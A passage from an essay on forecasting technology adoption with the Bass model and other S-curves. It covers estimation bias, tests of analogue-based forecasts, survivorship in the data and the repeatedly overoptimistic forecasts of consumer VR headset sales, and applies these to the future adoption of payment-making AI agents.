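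Higher abandonment can remove the S-shape. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, if more than about 25 percent of users leave each year, the number of current users grows fastest at launch, so a forecaster would be wrong to wait for growth to speed up. The number then levels off below a third of the ceiling. An abandonment rate that high is quite possible because users can so easily withdraw permission to pay.

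Ignoring abandonment also distorts the estimates. When Libai and colleagues fitted the ordinary Bass model to subscriber numbers for the three services, its estimated ceilings were on average 30 percent lower than those from their own model. But their correction isn't always believable. It raises the ceiling for cable television from 74.7 million subscribers to 144.9 million, more than the number of US households at the time.

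### Whether q measures copying

A high q doesn't necessarily mean that people copy one another or act on recommendations, though it is often taken as evidence that they do. Peres and colleagues point out that the equation only requires adoption to become more likely as the number of adopters grows, which can happen without anyone talking. DVD players became more useful as more films came out on DVD, and customers could tell which format was winning from the shelves of a rental shop. People also adopt things to show status or membership of a group. Agents that make payments probably become more useful to each user as more shops and suppliers accept payments from them. In that case, progress in signing up merchants would predict future adoption better than how warmly users recommend their agents.

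A more serious problem is that q can be high even when adopters don't influence each other. Van den Bulte and Stremersch (2004) showed that differences in income can produce the same curve as imitation. Incomes then act as the thresholds described earlier. Sales speed up when a falling price reaches the large group with middle incomes, and this appears in the Bass model as imitation.

The households in the earlier threshold example valued a device at $500 on average, with a standard deviation of $150. Suppose the price now starts at $760 and falls by $40 a year. By year 5, 34 percent of households have bought the device, and by year 10, 82 percent have. The Bass curve with p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 gives 33 and 81 percent, and the two curves are never more than about four percentage points apart. A forecaster with only the sales figures would estimate a q of around 0.38, even though the households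 ignore each other.

The two explanations lead to very different forecasts if conditions change. Suppose the price stops falling after year 5 and stays at $560. Adoption stops at 34 percent if households have been responding only to price, but still reaches 81 percent by year 10 if they have been copying each other and the price never mattered. Forecasts for agents would differ in the same way if their error rates stopped falling, or if card companies declined to extend refunds to purchases that agents make. Under thresholds, a free trial affects only the person who takes it, while under imitation each extra user also makes others more likely to adopt.

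Copying may still be important. Peres and colleagues cite growing evidence that personal communication matters, and they credit Van den Bulte and Stremersch with finding that competition for status can also drive growth. Most products probably spread through a mixture of influence and falling barriers, but we can't tell the proportions from the shape of the curve.

A q borrowed from an analogue may therefore also reflect the analogue's price history. The q of a device that got cheaper every year for a decade partly reflects those price cuts, so it will be too high for an agent whose subscription price stays flat, unless some other barrier falls as quickly. It helps to check how the analogue's price and quality changed while it spread.

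Other data can help separate the explanations. If firms adopt agents soon after a price cut or a fall in error rates, whatever their competitors are doing, thresholds are the better explanation. If, among similar firms facing the same prices and error rates, those whose suppliers or competitors already use agents adopt first, influence becomes more likely. But this pattern could also arise because firms in the same trade have similar needs.

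Until such data exist, the forecaster should run both versions and give each a probability. In the example where the price stops falling, averaging the two equally gives 58 percent adoption by year 10, which neither version predicts. Reporting both 34 and 81 percent, with a probability for each, is more informative, especially to someone deciding how much to invest.

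## Checking Bass-type forecasts against what happened

In 1992, Bass and several colleagues forecast how many American households would subscribe to satellite television in the five years after DirecTV's planned launch in 1994. *DIRECTV* (Bass, Gordon, Ferguson and colleagues, 2001) reports that they took some of the Bass model's parameters from a survey of potential customers' intentions and the rest from an analogous earlier product. For this, managers chose cable television in the 1980s over colour television in the 1960s.

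The forecasters called their prediction of satellite TV subscribers "quite good". Subscribers grew from 400,000 in 1994 to 10 million in 1999, according to Chicago Booth's *Consumers and Their Satellite Dishes*. Next TV's *DBS Eyes Record Sales in 2000* gives more than 11 million homes by the end of November 1999. Measured growth also depends on who counts as a new subscriber. That November, DirecTV signed 150,000 new customers and transferred another 77,000 from PrimeStar, a satellite service it had bought. Counting the PrimeStar customers as new would raise DirecTV's growth for the month by about half.

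This was an out-of-sample test, meaning that it checked the forecast against data not used to make it, but it covered only five yearly observations of a single product. Each year's total includes most of the previous year's subscribers, so a forecast that is close in one year will probably be close in the next. Forecasters are also more likely to publish a success than a failure. People surveyed in 1992 could compare satellite television with cable, but a finance director has nothing so familiar to compare with an agent that pays suppliers.

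Other tests of forecasts from analogues were even smaller. In *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales*, Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013) note that one earlier study checked its forecasts against two data points and another against none. They set out to run a much larger test.

### Twenty-one electronics products

Goodwin and colleagues started with American sales figures for 97 consumer electronics products. They used products launched before 1995 as analogues and later ones as targets, and estimated the analogues' p and q only from sales up to 1995. They dropped analogues whose data covered too few years, started long after launch or gave impossible parameters. This left 23 analogues, such as fax machines and cordless telephones, and 21 targets, including digital cameras, DVD players and smartphones. The targets had 210 yearly sales figures in total.

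The researchers measured error by averaging the size of the yearly misses and dividing by the product's average yearly sales. If a product sells 2 million units in an average year, an error of 50 percent means the forecast misses by an average of 1 million units a year. Forecasting zero sales every year would give an error of 100 percent.

| Source of p and q | Mean error |
|---|---|
| The product's own sales, with hindsight | 13.7% |
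| The analogue that turned out to fit best | 30.1% |
| Average of all 23 analogues | 53.3% |
| Average of the five most similar analogues | 53.4% |
| Regression on the product's features | 53.8% |
| Weighted average of the three most similar | 59.4% |
| The single most similar analogue | 64.9% |
| Published averages for nine electronics products | 69.0% |
| One analogue picked at random | 69.3% |
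| Published averages for 13 electronics products | 103.1% |

Most of the error comes from not knowing p and q in advance, and only a small part comes from the Bass curve itself. With hindsight, the curve fits to within 13.7 percent, even though the data include replacement purchases and the model describes first purchases. A forecaster who could identify the best analogue in advance would still miss by 30 percent, because no earlier product followed quite the same path.

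The single most similar analogue did not produce significantly better forecasts than one picked at random. The researchers measured similarity on 13 features, including whether a product was portable, how soon a new version would replace it and how many days an average earner would have to work to buy it. Averaging several analogues did help, but using more than five or six added little. Some forecasts were still poor with all 23 averaged, and the error ranged from 12 percent for cable receivers to 116 percent for personal video recorders.

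Published averages performed worst, and one set did slightly worse than forecasting no sales. Excluding personal video recorders reduces the error, but only to 90 percent. The published values came from older products, and q was generally higher for the newer ones. Even the researchers' own regression underestimated q by 0.26 on average. The values p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 in the earlier worked example are also averages from old studies, so they are convenient for illustration but weak evidence about agents.

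Goodwin and colleagues also examined 54 products in five groups, from farm equipment to consumer electronics, and found no significant difference between the groups in p or q. Products within a group may differ as much as products in different groups. Forecasters therefore need a better reason to choose a product as an analogue for AI agents than that both are software.

Errors in real forecasts would be larger than those in the table, because the researchers gave every method a ceiling estimated from the target product's own later sales. If a forecaster's ceiling is 20 percent too low and everything else is perfect, every year's sales forecast will be 20 percent too low. Using later sales also hides the risk of failure, because a product that sells badly gets a low ceiling and its forecast can still look accurate. Goodwin and colleagues cite a 1967 study of 16 firms whose forecasts for new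 consumer products missed by 49 percent on average, on a slightly different measure. Those firms didn't know the ceiling in advance, so the 53 percent error from analogues, which were given the ceiling, doesn't suggest much improvement.

In a later review, *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series*, Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014) conclude that no single method is likely to produce accurate forecasts before launch. They recommend building the forecast around a formal model and using other methods for individual steps, such as estimating the ceiling. They add that forecasters should ideally give a probability distribution for each future year but rarely, if ever, do. For example, a forecast of 200 firms in 2030 is much less useful without an indication of how likely 100 or 400 would be.

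### Why early fits mislead

Once a few years of adoption data exist, a forecaster can fit the Bass model to them instead of relying on analogues. But early data may not reveal the ceiling, as the earlier example of two curves with ceilings of 300 and 600 firms showed. The estimates also tend to err in one direction.

Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, studied how nonlinear least squares estimates change as data accumulate. In many published studies, the estimated ceiling was close to the number of people who had already adopted, as if growth were about to end. Across 12 innovations, for each 10 percent rise in observed adoption, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5 percent, q fell by 10 percent and p rose by 15 percent. If a fit gives a ceiling of 200 firms and a q of 0.50, and 10 percent more firms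 have adopted by the next fit, the new estimates would typically be about 210 firms and 0.45.

Falling prices or a growing population could cause some of this drift, because the basic model leaves them out. But when Van den Bulte and Lilien simulated data from a true Bass curve with random noise, the estimates drifted by about the same amount. In conditions typical of marketing studies, the estimates of m and p can each be 20 percent too low and the estimate of q 30 percent too high. The bias grows with the noise and shrinks with more observations and as adoption approaches the ceiling.

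To see how much this could matter, take a true curve with m = 100 firms, p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. If all three biases occur together at full size, the forecaster estimates m = 80, p = 0.024 and q = 0.494. The two curves then predict:

| Year | True curve | Biased fit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33 firms | 29 firms |
| 10 | 81 firms | 71 firms |
| 15 | 97 firms | 79 firms |

In the early years, the high q partly makes up for the low ceiling, so the fit looks reasonable. By year 15 the fitted curve is 18 firms too low, and it cannot close the gap because it has almost reached its ceiling.

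Ceiling estimates can also drift down as data accumulate, so a forecaster can't correct them by raising every early estimate by a quarter. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that the direction depends on how the true curve differs from the Bass shape. If adoption has a longer tail of late adopters than the Bass model allows, estimates of the ceiling and p fall as data accumulate, and q rises. If the curve is skewed the other way, the ceiling and p rise and q falls, which is the more familiar pattern. Both patterns appeared in their simulations and in 12 real data sets.

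A more flexible model can take on either shape, but with little data the extra flexibility mostly lets it fit noise. Bemmaor and Lee tested a model that contains the Bass model as a special case. On real data it was more accurate one period ahead, but its accuracy fell faster than the Bass model's at two and three periods ahead. Van den Bulte and Lilien found that adding parameters made the drift larger in the six innovations they checked.

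The bias can be far larger when adoption has barely begun. In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) simulated logistic curves with known ceilings and fitted each one using only the data up to a chosen stage. When adoption had reached 5 percent of the ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was 40 percent of its true value. The bias lasted until adoption in the data reached 30 to 40 percent of the ceiling.

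If the true ceiling were 300 firms, the median estimate would be 120, and the middle half of estimates would run from 60 to 165. These figures come from a fitting method whose assumption about noise matches the simulated data. Ordinary nonlinear least squares, which makes a different assumption about noise, would give a median of 210 firms, but the middle half would run from 60 to 6,000. Each simulation had 50 observations, far more than anyone has for agents.

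Wagenvoort's correction works because the growth rate and the noise can be estimated from early data much better than the ceiling can. The forecaster fits a curve, then simulates many new ones with the same growth rate and noise but a known ceiling, and fits each using data only up to the same stage. If the estimated ceilings average 40 percent of the true ones, the forecaster divides the original estimate by 0.4, so an estimate of 120 firms becomes 300. In the simulations, this removed most of the bias, and the middle half of the corrected estimates fell between 60 and 125 percent of the true ceiling.

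The correction assumes that the true curve is close to the chosen one and that the noise behaves as expected. Wagenvoort warns that it can make estimates worse for some types of noise. Real adoption of agents may not follow a logistic curve, and a change in a vendor's default settings is not random noise. The correction is probably most useful as a warning that early ceiling estimates are unreliable.

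### How other methods compare

A forecaster can also use the histories of many products instead of fitting each curve separately. Sood, James and Tellis (2007), in *Functional Data Analysis*, tested this on 760 series covering 21 products, such as microwave ovens and DVD players, in 70 countries. They applied each method to the first five or ten years of a series to predict how many new households would adopt in each of the next five years.

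Functional regression smooths each adoption curve and reduces it to a few scores. One score measures how high adoption has risen so far, and another measures whether growth came early or late. Two similar scores describe the speed of growth. The method then uses the other series to estimate what kind of growth usually follows a given set of scores. An augmented version also takes into account which product each series describes.

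The table gives the average error after five years of data, in percentage points of households adopting in the year.

| Method | 1 year ahead | 3 years ahead | 5 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the other series | 0.91 | 1.45 | 1.96 |
| Projection from the latest observation | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| Bass model fitted to each series alone | 0.30 | 1.24 | 1.95 |
| Functional regression | 0.24 | 0.81 | 1.58 |
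| Functional regression with product known | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.99 |

The Bass model forecast well one year ahead, and with ten years of data it was the most accurate of the study's seven methods at that range. Five years ahead, it did no better than ignoring the product's own history and guessing the average of other products. It was particularly poor at predicting the peak. With five years of data, it missed the date of the peak by an average of 9.6 years, compared with 5.8 years for guessing the average date.

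A few very large errors seem to have raised the Bass model's average error. In forecasts two years ahead, its mean error was about 40 percent higher than that of the augmented method, yet each was more accurate for half of the series. Sood and colleagues show cases in which a flat curve turned upwards in the last two years of data and the Bass model projected far too much growth. A forecaster who fits the model just after a popular agent launches could make the same mistake.

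The augmented method's advantage would probably be smaller for agents. In this test, a forecast for DVD players in one country could use data on DVD players in other countries, including from later years. No country has yet completed the adoption of agents that pay without approval, so forecasters have no equivalent data to use. The version that doesn't use the product's identity is a fairer guide, and it reduced the Bass model's error five years ahead by about a fifth. Even that version had five years of data. Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva say they knew of no test of the method on forecasts made before a product's launch.

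Wagenvoort ran a broader test, on 120 technologies ranging from railways and hybrid corn to heart transplants and twelfth-century monasteries. The main model in the thesis is the Bertalanffy–Richards curve:

F(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βk(t − t₀)))^(1/β)

F is again the share of the ceiling reached by time t. The early growth rate is k, t₀ moves the curve earlier or later, and β controls its symmetry. If β is 1, the curve is logistic and growth is fastest at 50 percent of the ceiling. Wagenvoort set β to 2/3 for every technology, which moves that point to about 46 percent.

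For each technology, Wagenvoort hid all the data after a certain stage, forecast the rest and compared the forecast with what happened. The thesis also tests the logistic and the Gompertz, an S-curve that grows fastest at 37 percent of the ceiling and then slows gradually. The next table converts the median errors into factors. A factor of 2 means the forecast was double or half the actual figure.

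| Share of ceiling reached at the time of the forecast | Bertalanffy–Richards | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The thesis describes errors from the 5 percent stage as typically within a factor of two, but its figures give about 2.5. On this record, if a forecaster at that stage predicted that 100 firms would let agents pay first by a certain year, the actual number would fall between about 40 and 250 roughly half the time.

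The Gompertz curve had the smallest typical error once a technology had reached 10 percent of its ceiling. Wagenvoort prefers the Bertalanffy–Richards curve because Gompertz forecasts were usually too low at early stages and were poorly calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities did not match well with how often the events happened. That is a good reason for anyone who needs probabilities, but someone who wants only a single best guess for a technology past the 10 percent stage could reasonably choose Gompertz.

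Wagenvoort's forecasts gave probabilities for a range of outcomes, so their calibration could be checked. At first they were overconfident, and adoption exceeded the upper end of the forecast range too often. At the 5 percent stage, the largest gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was 30 percentage points. Wagenvoort then widened the ranges, mostly at the upper end, and the gap fell to 14 points. It was still about 14 points when Wagenvoort chose the amount of widening with each technology left out in turn. The test isn't fully out-of-sample, though, because Wagenvoort chose β using the complete histories of all 120 technologies.

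Well-calibrated ranges can be very wide. Wagenvoort estimates that solar power has reached about 2 percent of its eventual ceiling, but the true share could be anywhere from 0.3 to 14 percent. The forecast for 2050 has a median of 80 petawatt-hours a year and a 90 percent range from 13 to 470, a 36-fold spread. The range for wind power, which is at an estimated 43 percent of its ceiling, is 4 to 17. Agents that act without routine review are probably closer to solar than to wind, since nobody can tell whether today's users are 1 percent or 20 percent of the eventual total.

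Outside information about the stage of adoption can reduce forecast error. When Wagenvoort repeated the test with starting assumptions that roughly reflected how far each technology had spread, forecasts from the 5 percent stage became substantially more accurate, but vaguer assumptions made them worse. Forecasts for agents may therefore improve more from a careful estimate of how many firms have suppliers to pay, and how many of those have auditors who would let an agent pay them, than from a better curve.

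In Wagenvoort's thesis, the Bass model did clearly worse than the Bertalanffy–Richards curve. Its forecasts were too low and its probabilities were poorly calibrated. But Wagenvoort draws no strong conclusion from this, because the starting assumptions had not been adjusted for the Bass model. They place t₀ well after the early data, which makes sense for the middle of an S-curve, but in the thesis's Bass formula t₀ is the launch date, which must come before the data. Wagenvoort also fixed q at 14 times p for every technology, so the model couldn't account for stronger imitation in some products than in others. This is weak evidence against the Bass model, and the comparison by Sood and colleagues is more informative.

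### Which technologies the tests left out

Wagenvoort began with 1,362 data series and kept 120. Many of the exclusions were harmless, such as 302 duplicate records of the same technologies. But Wagenvoort needed complete S-curves to compare the forecasts with a known outcome, and so dropped 290 series in which adoption had not passed 80 percent of the estimated ceiling and another 211 with fewer than five observations below 35 percent. The test therefore measures how accurately the method forecasts technologies that went on to complete an S-curve, and nobody knows in advance whether a new technology will do so.

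Wagenvoort acknowledges a bias towards successful technologies and checked whether cleaning the data affected the results. Restoring 34 technologies that had been removed partly on personal judgement hardly changed the errors or calibration. However, those 34 had already met the requirement for a complete S-curve, so restoring them couldn't show what happens with technologies that stall or disappear.

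Another weakness of the completeness requirement is that it compares adoption with a fitted ceiling, which early fits often put too close to current adoption. A technology in the middle of its growth could therefore look nearly complete. Wagenvoort looked for such cases and removed satellite launches and high-speed rail because their growth showed no sign of levelling off. One of the checks was whether leaving out the last fifth of the data changed the estimated ceiling by more than half.

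The thesis also removes any period of decline before fitting the curves. This suits a study of how technologies reach their peak, but it treats a technology that people later abandoned as if it had stayed at its ceiling. Use of agents could fall early if firms withdraw permission after serious mistakes, and a forecast based on these curves would give that fall no probability.

Sood and colleagues similarly left out series in which yearly adoption had not yet peaked. The published error figures therefore apply to agents only if agents succeed. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance that almost no firms will ever let agents pay first. If the range from 40 to 250 firms has a 50 percent chance of containing the outcome when agents succeed, its overall chance is only 35 percent.

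## Allowing for products that never take off: consumer virtual reality

The Bass model can represent a failed product only through a low ceiling on the number of adopters. If p is above zero, everyone counted in that ceiling eventually adopts. A forecaster who borrows p and q from earlier products and takes the ceiling from a survey of intentions has therefore assumed success before seeing any sales.

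Those earlier products mostly succeeded, because researchers often drop failed products, which have short sales records. Research on market pioneers, the firms that first sell a new type of product, once had the same problem. The course notes *Strategic Dynamic Models* explain that earlier studies relied on databases of surviving firms. Golder and Tellis (1993) instead traced pioneers through business magazines of the time and found that nearly half had failed. This isn't a failure rate for technologies, because a product can succeed after the first firm to sell it has failed.

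### When sales take off

In *Will It Ever Fly?*, Golder and Tellis (1997) published the first analysis of takeoff. They point out that diffusion researchers often start their data at takeoff, which leaves out the slow years before it. For products launched after the Second World War, this slow period lasted six years on average. A forecaster who uses parameters from such data to project growth from a product's launch could therefore expect rapid growth about six years too soon.

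The course notes *Take-off Disruption* list 31 product categories in the study: 11 consumer durables that diffusion researchers usually examine, 10 recent ones and 10 added during peer review. Golder and Tellis dated each takeoff to the first year in which a product's percentage sales growth passed a threshold based on its existing sales. The threshold was higher for products with small sales, because tiny sales can double without the product taking off. This rule correctly identified the takeoff in over 90 percent of the categories, and sales rose by more than 400 percent on average at takeoff.

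In the 16 post-war categories, the average price at takeoff was 63 percent of the launch price, and only 1.7 percent of the market had bought the product. That is far below the 10 to 20 percent at which Rogers placed takeoff, so a forecaster who waits for Rogers's range may notice takeoff years late. Many products took off at prices near $1,000, $500 or $100. Pre-war products took an average of 18 years to take off.

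To predict the date, Golder and Tellis used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a product takes off in a given year if it hasn't already done so:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βz)

The baseline chance, h₀(t), depends on the number of years since launch. z contains the product's characteristics, such as its price and how many people own it, and β sets how strongly they affect the chance. The expected average error was 1.9 years for predictions made at launch and 1.2 years for predictions made one year ahead. An error in years is defined only for products that take off. Price is also an awkward predictor because makers can cut prices once sales grow, as Golder and Tellis acknowledge.

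In *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations*, Agarwal and Bayus (2002) argue that the first versions of a product are primitive, and that sales take off after new firms enter the market and improve it. They doubt that price cuts are the main cause. *Global Takeoff of New Products* (Chandrasekaran and Tellis, 2008), a study of 16 products in 31 countries, found that timing also varies with wealth and culture, and between products for work and products for fun. The six-year average is therefore a weak guide to when any single product will take off.

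### Forecasts of virtual reality sales in 2016

A virtual reality (VR) headset shows a 3D scene that shifts as the wearer's head moves. Three high-end consumer models went on sale in 2016: HTC's Vive, Sony's PlayStation VR and the Rift from Oculus, which Facebook (now Meta) owned. Cheaper products, such as Samsung's Gear VR, held a smartphone in front of the wearer's eyes.

The research firm SuperData expected Sony to sell 2.6 million PlayStation VR headsets that year, then cut its forecast in late November to 745,000, about 29% of the original figure. ChannelNews' *VR Experts Scale Back Growth Forecast Amid Disappointing PSVR Sales* reports that SuperData attributed the cut to poor Black Friday sales, scarce supply at launch and little marketing by Sony.

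Other forecasts for 2016 were better. Deloitte's *Virtual reality (VR)* (2016) predicted sales of about 2.5 million headsets, including 1 to 1.75 million high-end ones. According to MIT Technology Review, the research firm Canalys expected sales of more than 2 million high-end headsets by the end of the year, including 800,000 PlayStation VRs, 500,000 Vives and 400,000 Rifts. Deloitte's forecast was only slightly low for high-end headsets but far too low for phone-based ones. It predicted sales of at least 500,000, while SuperData estimated that the Gear VR alone sold 2.3 million.

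In April, IDC (2016), a firm that tracks electronics shipments, forecast 9.6 million VR headsets for the year, including phone-based ones. In December, it counted 10.1 million in *Augmented and Virtual Reality Headsets Expected to Grow*. *VR Sales Numbers Are Wet Blanket on Adoption Hopes* (Roberts, 2017) gives SuperData's final count, which also includes phone-based headsets, as only 6.3 million. IDC's forecast was therefore about 5 percent below its own count and about 50 percent above SuperData's. The two counts differ by more than the total sales of high-end headsets.

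Neil Schneider, who ran an industry group, forecast sales of high-end headsets from the number of computers with powerful enough graphics cards. He predicted about half a million headsets like the Rift and Vive, including those for developers. Display Daily's *Schneider Told You So* praises the forecast, although Canalys put the actual figure at about 900,000. His method still identified a limit on sales that anyone could check, and it would have ruled out forecasts of several million.

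Golder and Tellis's approach could easily have given a false alarm in 2016. Neowin's *VR headset sales are about to skyrocket* reports that 350,000 headsets shipped in 2015, mostly developer kits, so IDC's count rose almost thirtyfold in a year. But most of the new headsets were holders for phones, and Samsung gave many of them away with phone orders.

### Forecasts for 2020 and later

The long-range forecasts were much worse. Most of those below also cover augmented reality (AR) headsets, which add images to the wearer's view of the real world, but AR was a small part of the market for most of the period.

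Goldman Sachs forecast 125 million headsets a year by 2025. ABI Research's *Virtual Reality Devices to Ship 43 Million Units by 2020* covered only VR. IDC repeatedly revised its forecasts, including those in EMSNow's *Virtual Reality Moves from the Pocket to the PC and Console* and in *Demand for augmented reality/virtual reality headsets expected to rebound in 2018* (2018).

IDC's *AR/VR Headset Shipments Grew Dramatically in 2021* reports that 11.2 million headsets shipped in 2021, up 92.1 percent, which implies 5.8 million in 2020. IDC's *Global Shipments of AR/VR Headsets Decline Sharply in 2022* (2023) puts 2022 shipments at 8.8 million. Cyprus Mail's *Meta and Google push industry towards XR glasses* (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia expects shipments to fall 12 percent to 6.2 million in 2026, which implies about 7 million in 2025.

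| Forecast | Target year | Forecast shipments | Actual shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABI Research, 2015, VR only | 2020 | 43 million | Under 6 million |
| Goldman Sachs, January 2016 | 2025 | 125 million | About 7 million |
| IDC, April 2016 | 2020 | Over 110 million | 5.8 million |
| IDC, December 2016 | 2020 | 76 million | 5.8 million |
| IDC, late 2017 | 2021 | 59.2 million | 11.2 million |
| IDC, March 2018 | 2022 | 68.9 million | 8.8 million |
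| IDC, March 2022 | 2026 | Over 50 million | 6.2 million expected |

Even the expected figure for 2026 may be too high. Telecompaper's *Global XR headwear shipments fall 39% in H1 on headset slump* reports that Omdia counted only 1.9 million shipments in the first half of the year.

Goldman Sachs considered its forecast cautious because it assumed far slower adoption than for smartphones or tablets, but both of those products had been great successes, so the forecast still assumed that virtual reality would succeed. Even its pessimistic "delayed uptake" scenario had hardware revenue of $15 billion in 2025. In 2024 Meta earned about $2.9 billion from 5.6 million Quest headsets and Apple about $1.4 billion from 390,000 Vision Pros, according to *Apple, Meta ship significantly fewer VR headsets in 2025*. The two companies shipped about 80 percent of all headsets that year, so the scenario was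 probably too high by a factor of about three.

IDC's forecasts of the next recovery also failed repeatedly. The table compares later figures with forecasts from IDC's March 2022 release, IDC (2022), IDC (2023), *Mixed and Extended Reality Headsets to Drive Strong Growth Through 2028* (2024) and *Growth Expected to Pause for AR/VR Headsets* (2025). For 2025, it uses VR shipments from Counterpoint Research's *Global XR AR & VR Headsets Model Shipments Tracker*.

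| IDC forecast from | Target year | Forecast change | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 2022 | +46.9% | −20.9% |
| December 2022 | 2023 | +31.5% | −23.5% |
| December 2023 | 2024 | +46.4% | +10% |
| September 2024 | 2025 | +41.4% | −28% (VR only) |
| March 2025 | 2026 | +87% | +9.5% expected |

All of these forecasts were too high, whereas random errors would have made some too low. Each time, IDC postponed the predicted recovery but still assumed it would come. Its latest release, *Display Glasses Carry the Market as Headset Demand Cools*, forecasts growth of 78.6 percent in 2027.

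That growth would come largely from glasses, and IDC now expects pure VR headsets to disappear from the market. Changing which products are counted can make a failed forecast look better. *XR Market Grew 44.4% in 2025 as Smart Glasses Redefine the Category* (Ubrani and Llamas, 2026) reports that most devices in this wider market are glasses without any display. Shipments of Quest headsets fell by 42.3 percent in 2025.

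### Fitting a curve to the growth years

A forecaster at the end of 2021 could have used several years of rising sales instead of analysts' opinions. The forecaster would first have had to exclude phone-based headsets, because their sales collapsed while sales of other headsets grew. Display Daily's *IDC* reports that IDC expected 4.2 million other headsets to ship in 2018, up 31 percent, which implies 3.2 million in 2017. If few phone-based headsets were still selling by 2020, the totals of 5.8 million headsets in 2020 and 11.2 million in 2021 continue the series.

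The constant annual growth rate that best fits these four years is about 33 percent. Extending that fit gives 12.7 million headsets in 2022 and 30 million in 2025. Actual shipments were 8.8 million and about 7 million.

Fitting the Bass model also requires the number of headsets sold in 2019 and the total sold before 2017. Reasonable guesses are 4.9 million for 2019, which assumes that sales grew by the same percentage in 2019 and 2020, and 2 million for the years before 2017. Ordinary least squares then gives no ceiling, because sales were still accelerating in 2021, so the forecaster has to supply one. With a ceiling of 100 million buyers, less than half of the 216 million VR gamers Goldman Sachs expected by 2025, the best fit has p = 0.012 and q = 0.54. It predicts that sales will peak at 14.1 million in 2023 and fall to 11.4 million in 2025. Its predicted sales from 2022 to 2025 total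 52 million, but only about 30 million headsets shipped in that period.

The jump in 2021 causes much of the error. IDC later attributed the jump to Meta's Quest 2 headset and to people stuck at home with money to spend on entertainment. Without 2021, the best-fitting growth rate is about 21 percent, which still predicts 16 million headsets for 2025. A forecaster couldn't tell from the sales figures alone whether the pandemic had started a takeoff or brought forward later purchases.

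### Why headsets stalled

Price was an obvious barrier at first, but it doesn't fully explain why consumer VR didn't take off. MIT Technology Review put the Rift with its controllers at $800 and the Vive at $700, and both needed a computer that cost around $1,000 or more. PlayStation VR cost $400 and worked with a console that 50 million homes already had, but it didn't take off either. Meta later sold over 20 million Quest 2s, which needed no computer, and sales still fell after 2021. Price better explains the failure of the Vision Pro, since Apple's revenue works out at about $3,600 per headset. Higher prices also hurt Meta in 2026, when it raised them to cover the cost of memory chips. Counterpoint Research's *Global XR (AR & VR Headsets) Market Share* (2026) reports that VR shipments in the second quarter were 18 percent lower than a year earlier.

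Before the main headsets went on sale, Deloitte warned that wearing one for long could make the face hot and sweaty, and that images lagging behind the head's movements could cause nausea. It also warned that excitement at trade fairs came from a few minutes of use by people who were unlikely to represent the wider public.

A shortage of games and other content made headsets less useful, and the small number of owners gave developers little reason to make more. In 2020 Omdia predicted that spending on VR content would grow from $1.1 billion that year to $4 billion in 2025, according to Game Developer. Omdia's *Reality check for VR* puts spending in 2024 at only $904 million.

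Low continued use probably best explains the decline after 2021. Omdia's *VR industry braces for setback* counts 23.6 million headsets in active use in 2023, and its next report counts 21.9 million in 2024. Jijiashvili (2024), an Omdia analyst, reports that consumers bought another 6.9 million that year. So about 8.6 million headsets must have fallen out of use in 2024, or 36 percent of those in use the year before. Some of their owners had bought a newer model, but Omdia found that few Quest 2 owners upgraded. In the earlier example with abandonment, a loss of that size would keep the number of users below a third of the ceiling.

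These figures don't show why people stopped. Discomfort and a lack of new games could both be causes. Dedicated players kept going. Roberts reports that people who played VR games in 2016 averaged 40 sessions a month. Headsets may suit a small group very well, in which case the forecasters' main error was setting the ceiling on adoption too high.

Smart glasses can now replace headsets for some uses, and Meta is moving its investment towards them, but they became popular too late to explain weak headset sales before 2021. Agarwal and Bayus's theory doesn't fit well either, because several large companies entered the market in 2016 without causing a takeoff, though Meta's share of nearly 80 percent by 2022 may have slowed later improvement.

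Consumer VR could still take off after ten years without lasting success, since products introduced before World War II took 18 years on average. But Meta, the largest headset maker, is no longer pushing hard for it. Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026) reports that Meta will release new VR devices only when it has "major breakthroughs". Meta has announced no new Quest, and its next VR product is a pair of $1,300 glasses due in spring 2027.

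### Did the makers promise these sales?

Road to VR's *What VR Headset Makers (not analysts) Have Actually Said About Sales Expectations* argues that the forecasting failure in 2016 was SuperData's, not the headset makers'. Sony had predicted "many hundreds of thousands" of PlayStation VR sales. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had compared the Rift with the first smartphones, which sold in the hundreds of thousands in their first year. Oculus said the technology might need five or ten years to meet the public's expectations. Road to VR had an interest in the dispute because it had co-written a market report with a competitor of SuperData, but the quotations support its case for 2016.

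The defence is weaker for later years. A Google manager told developers that "hundreds of millions of users" would have phones ready for its Daydream VR system within a couple of years. Zuckerberg wrote in 2014 that VR would someday be part of daily life for billions of people, but gave no date. Oculus's ten years have now passed.

Road to VR also thinks the press prefers the largest projections. If so, a forecaster who averages published forecasts will get a figure that is too high, even if analysts as a group are unbiased.

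### Estimating the chance of no takeoff

The safest correction is to estimate separately whether a product will ever take off and, if it does, when. Suppose a forecaster in 2016 had given VR headsets a 60 percent chance of taking off eventually. Suppose also that, if they were going to take off, they had a one in six chance of doing so each year, which makes the average wait six years. The probability that they will ever take off, after n years without a takeoff, is:

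0.6 × (5/6)ⁿ / (0.6 × (5/6)ⁿ + 0.4)

This probability falls to 33 percent after six years and 20 percent after ten. With an average wait of 18 years, it would still be 46 percent after ten. The result depends heavily on the assumed wait, but either way the probability falls with each year that passes without a takeoff. A forecaster who only moves the date back, as IDC did, doesn't lower the probability.

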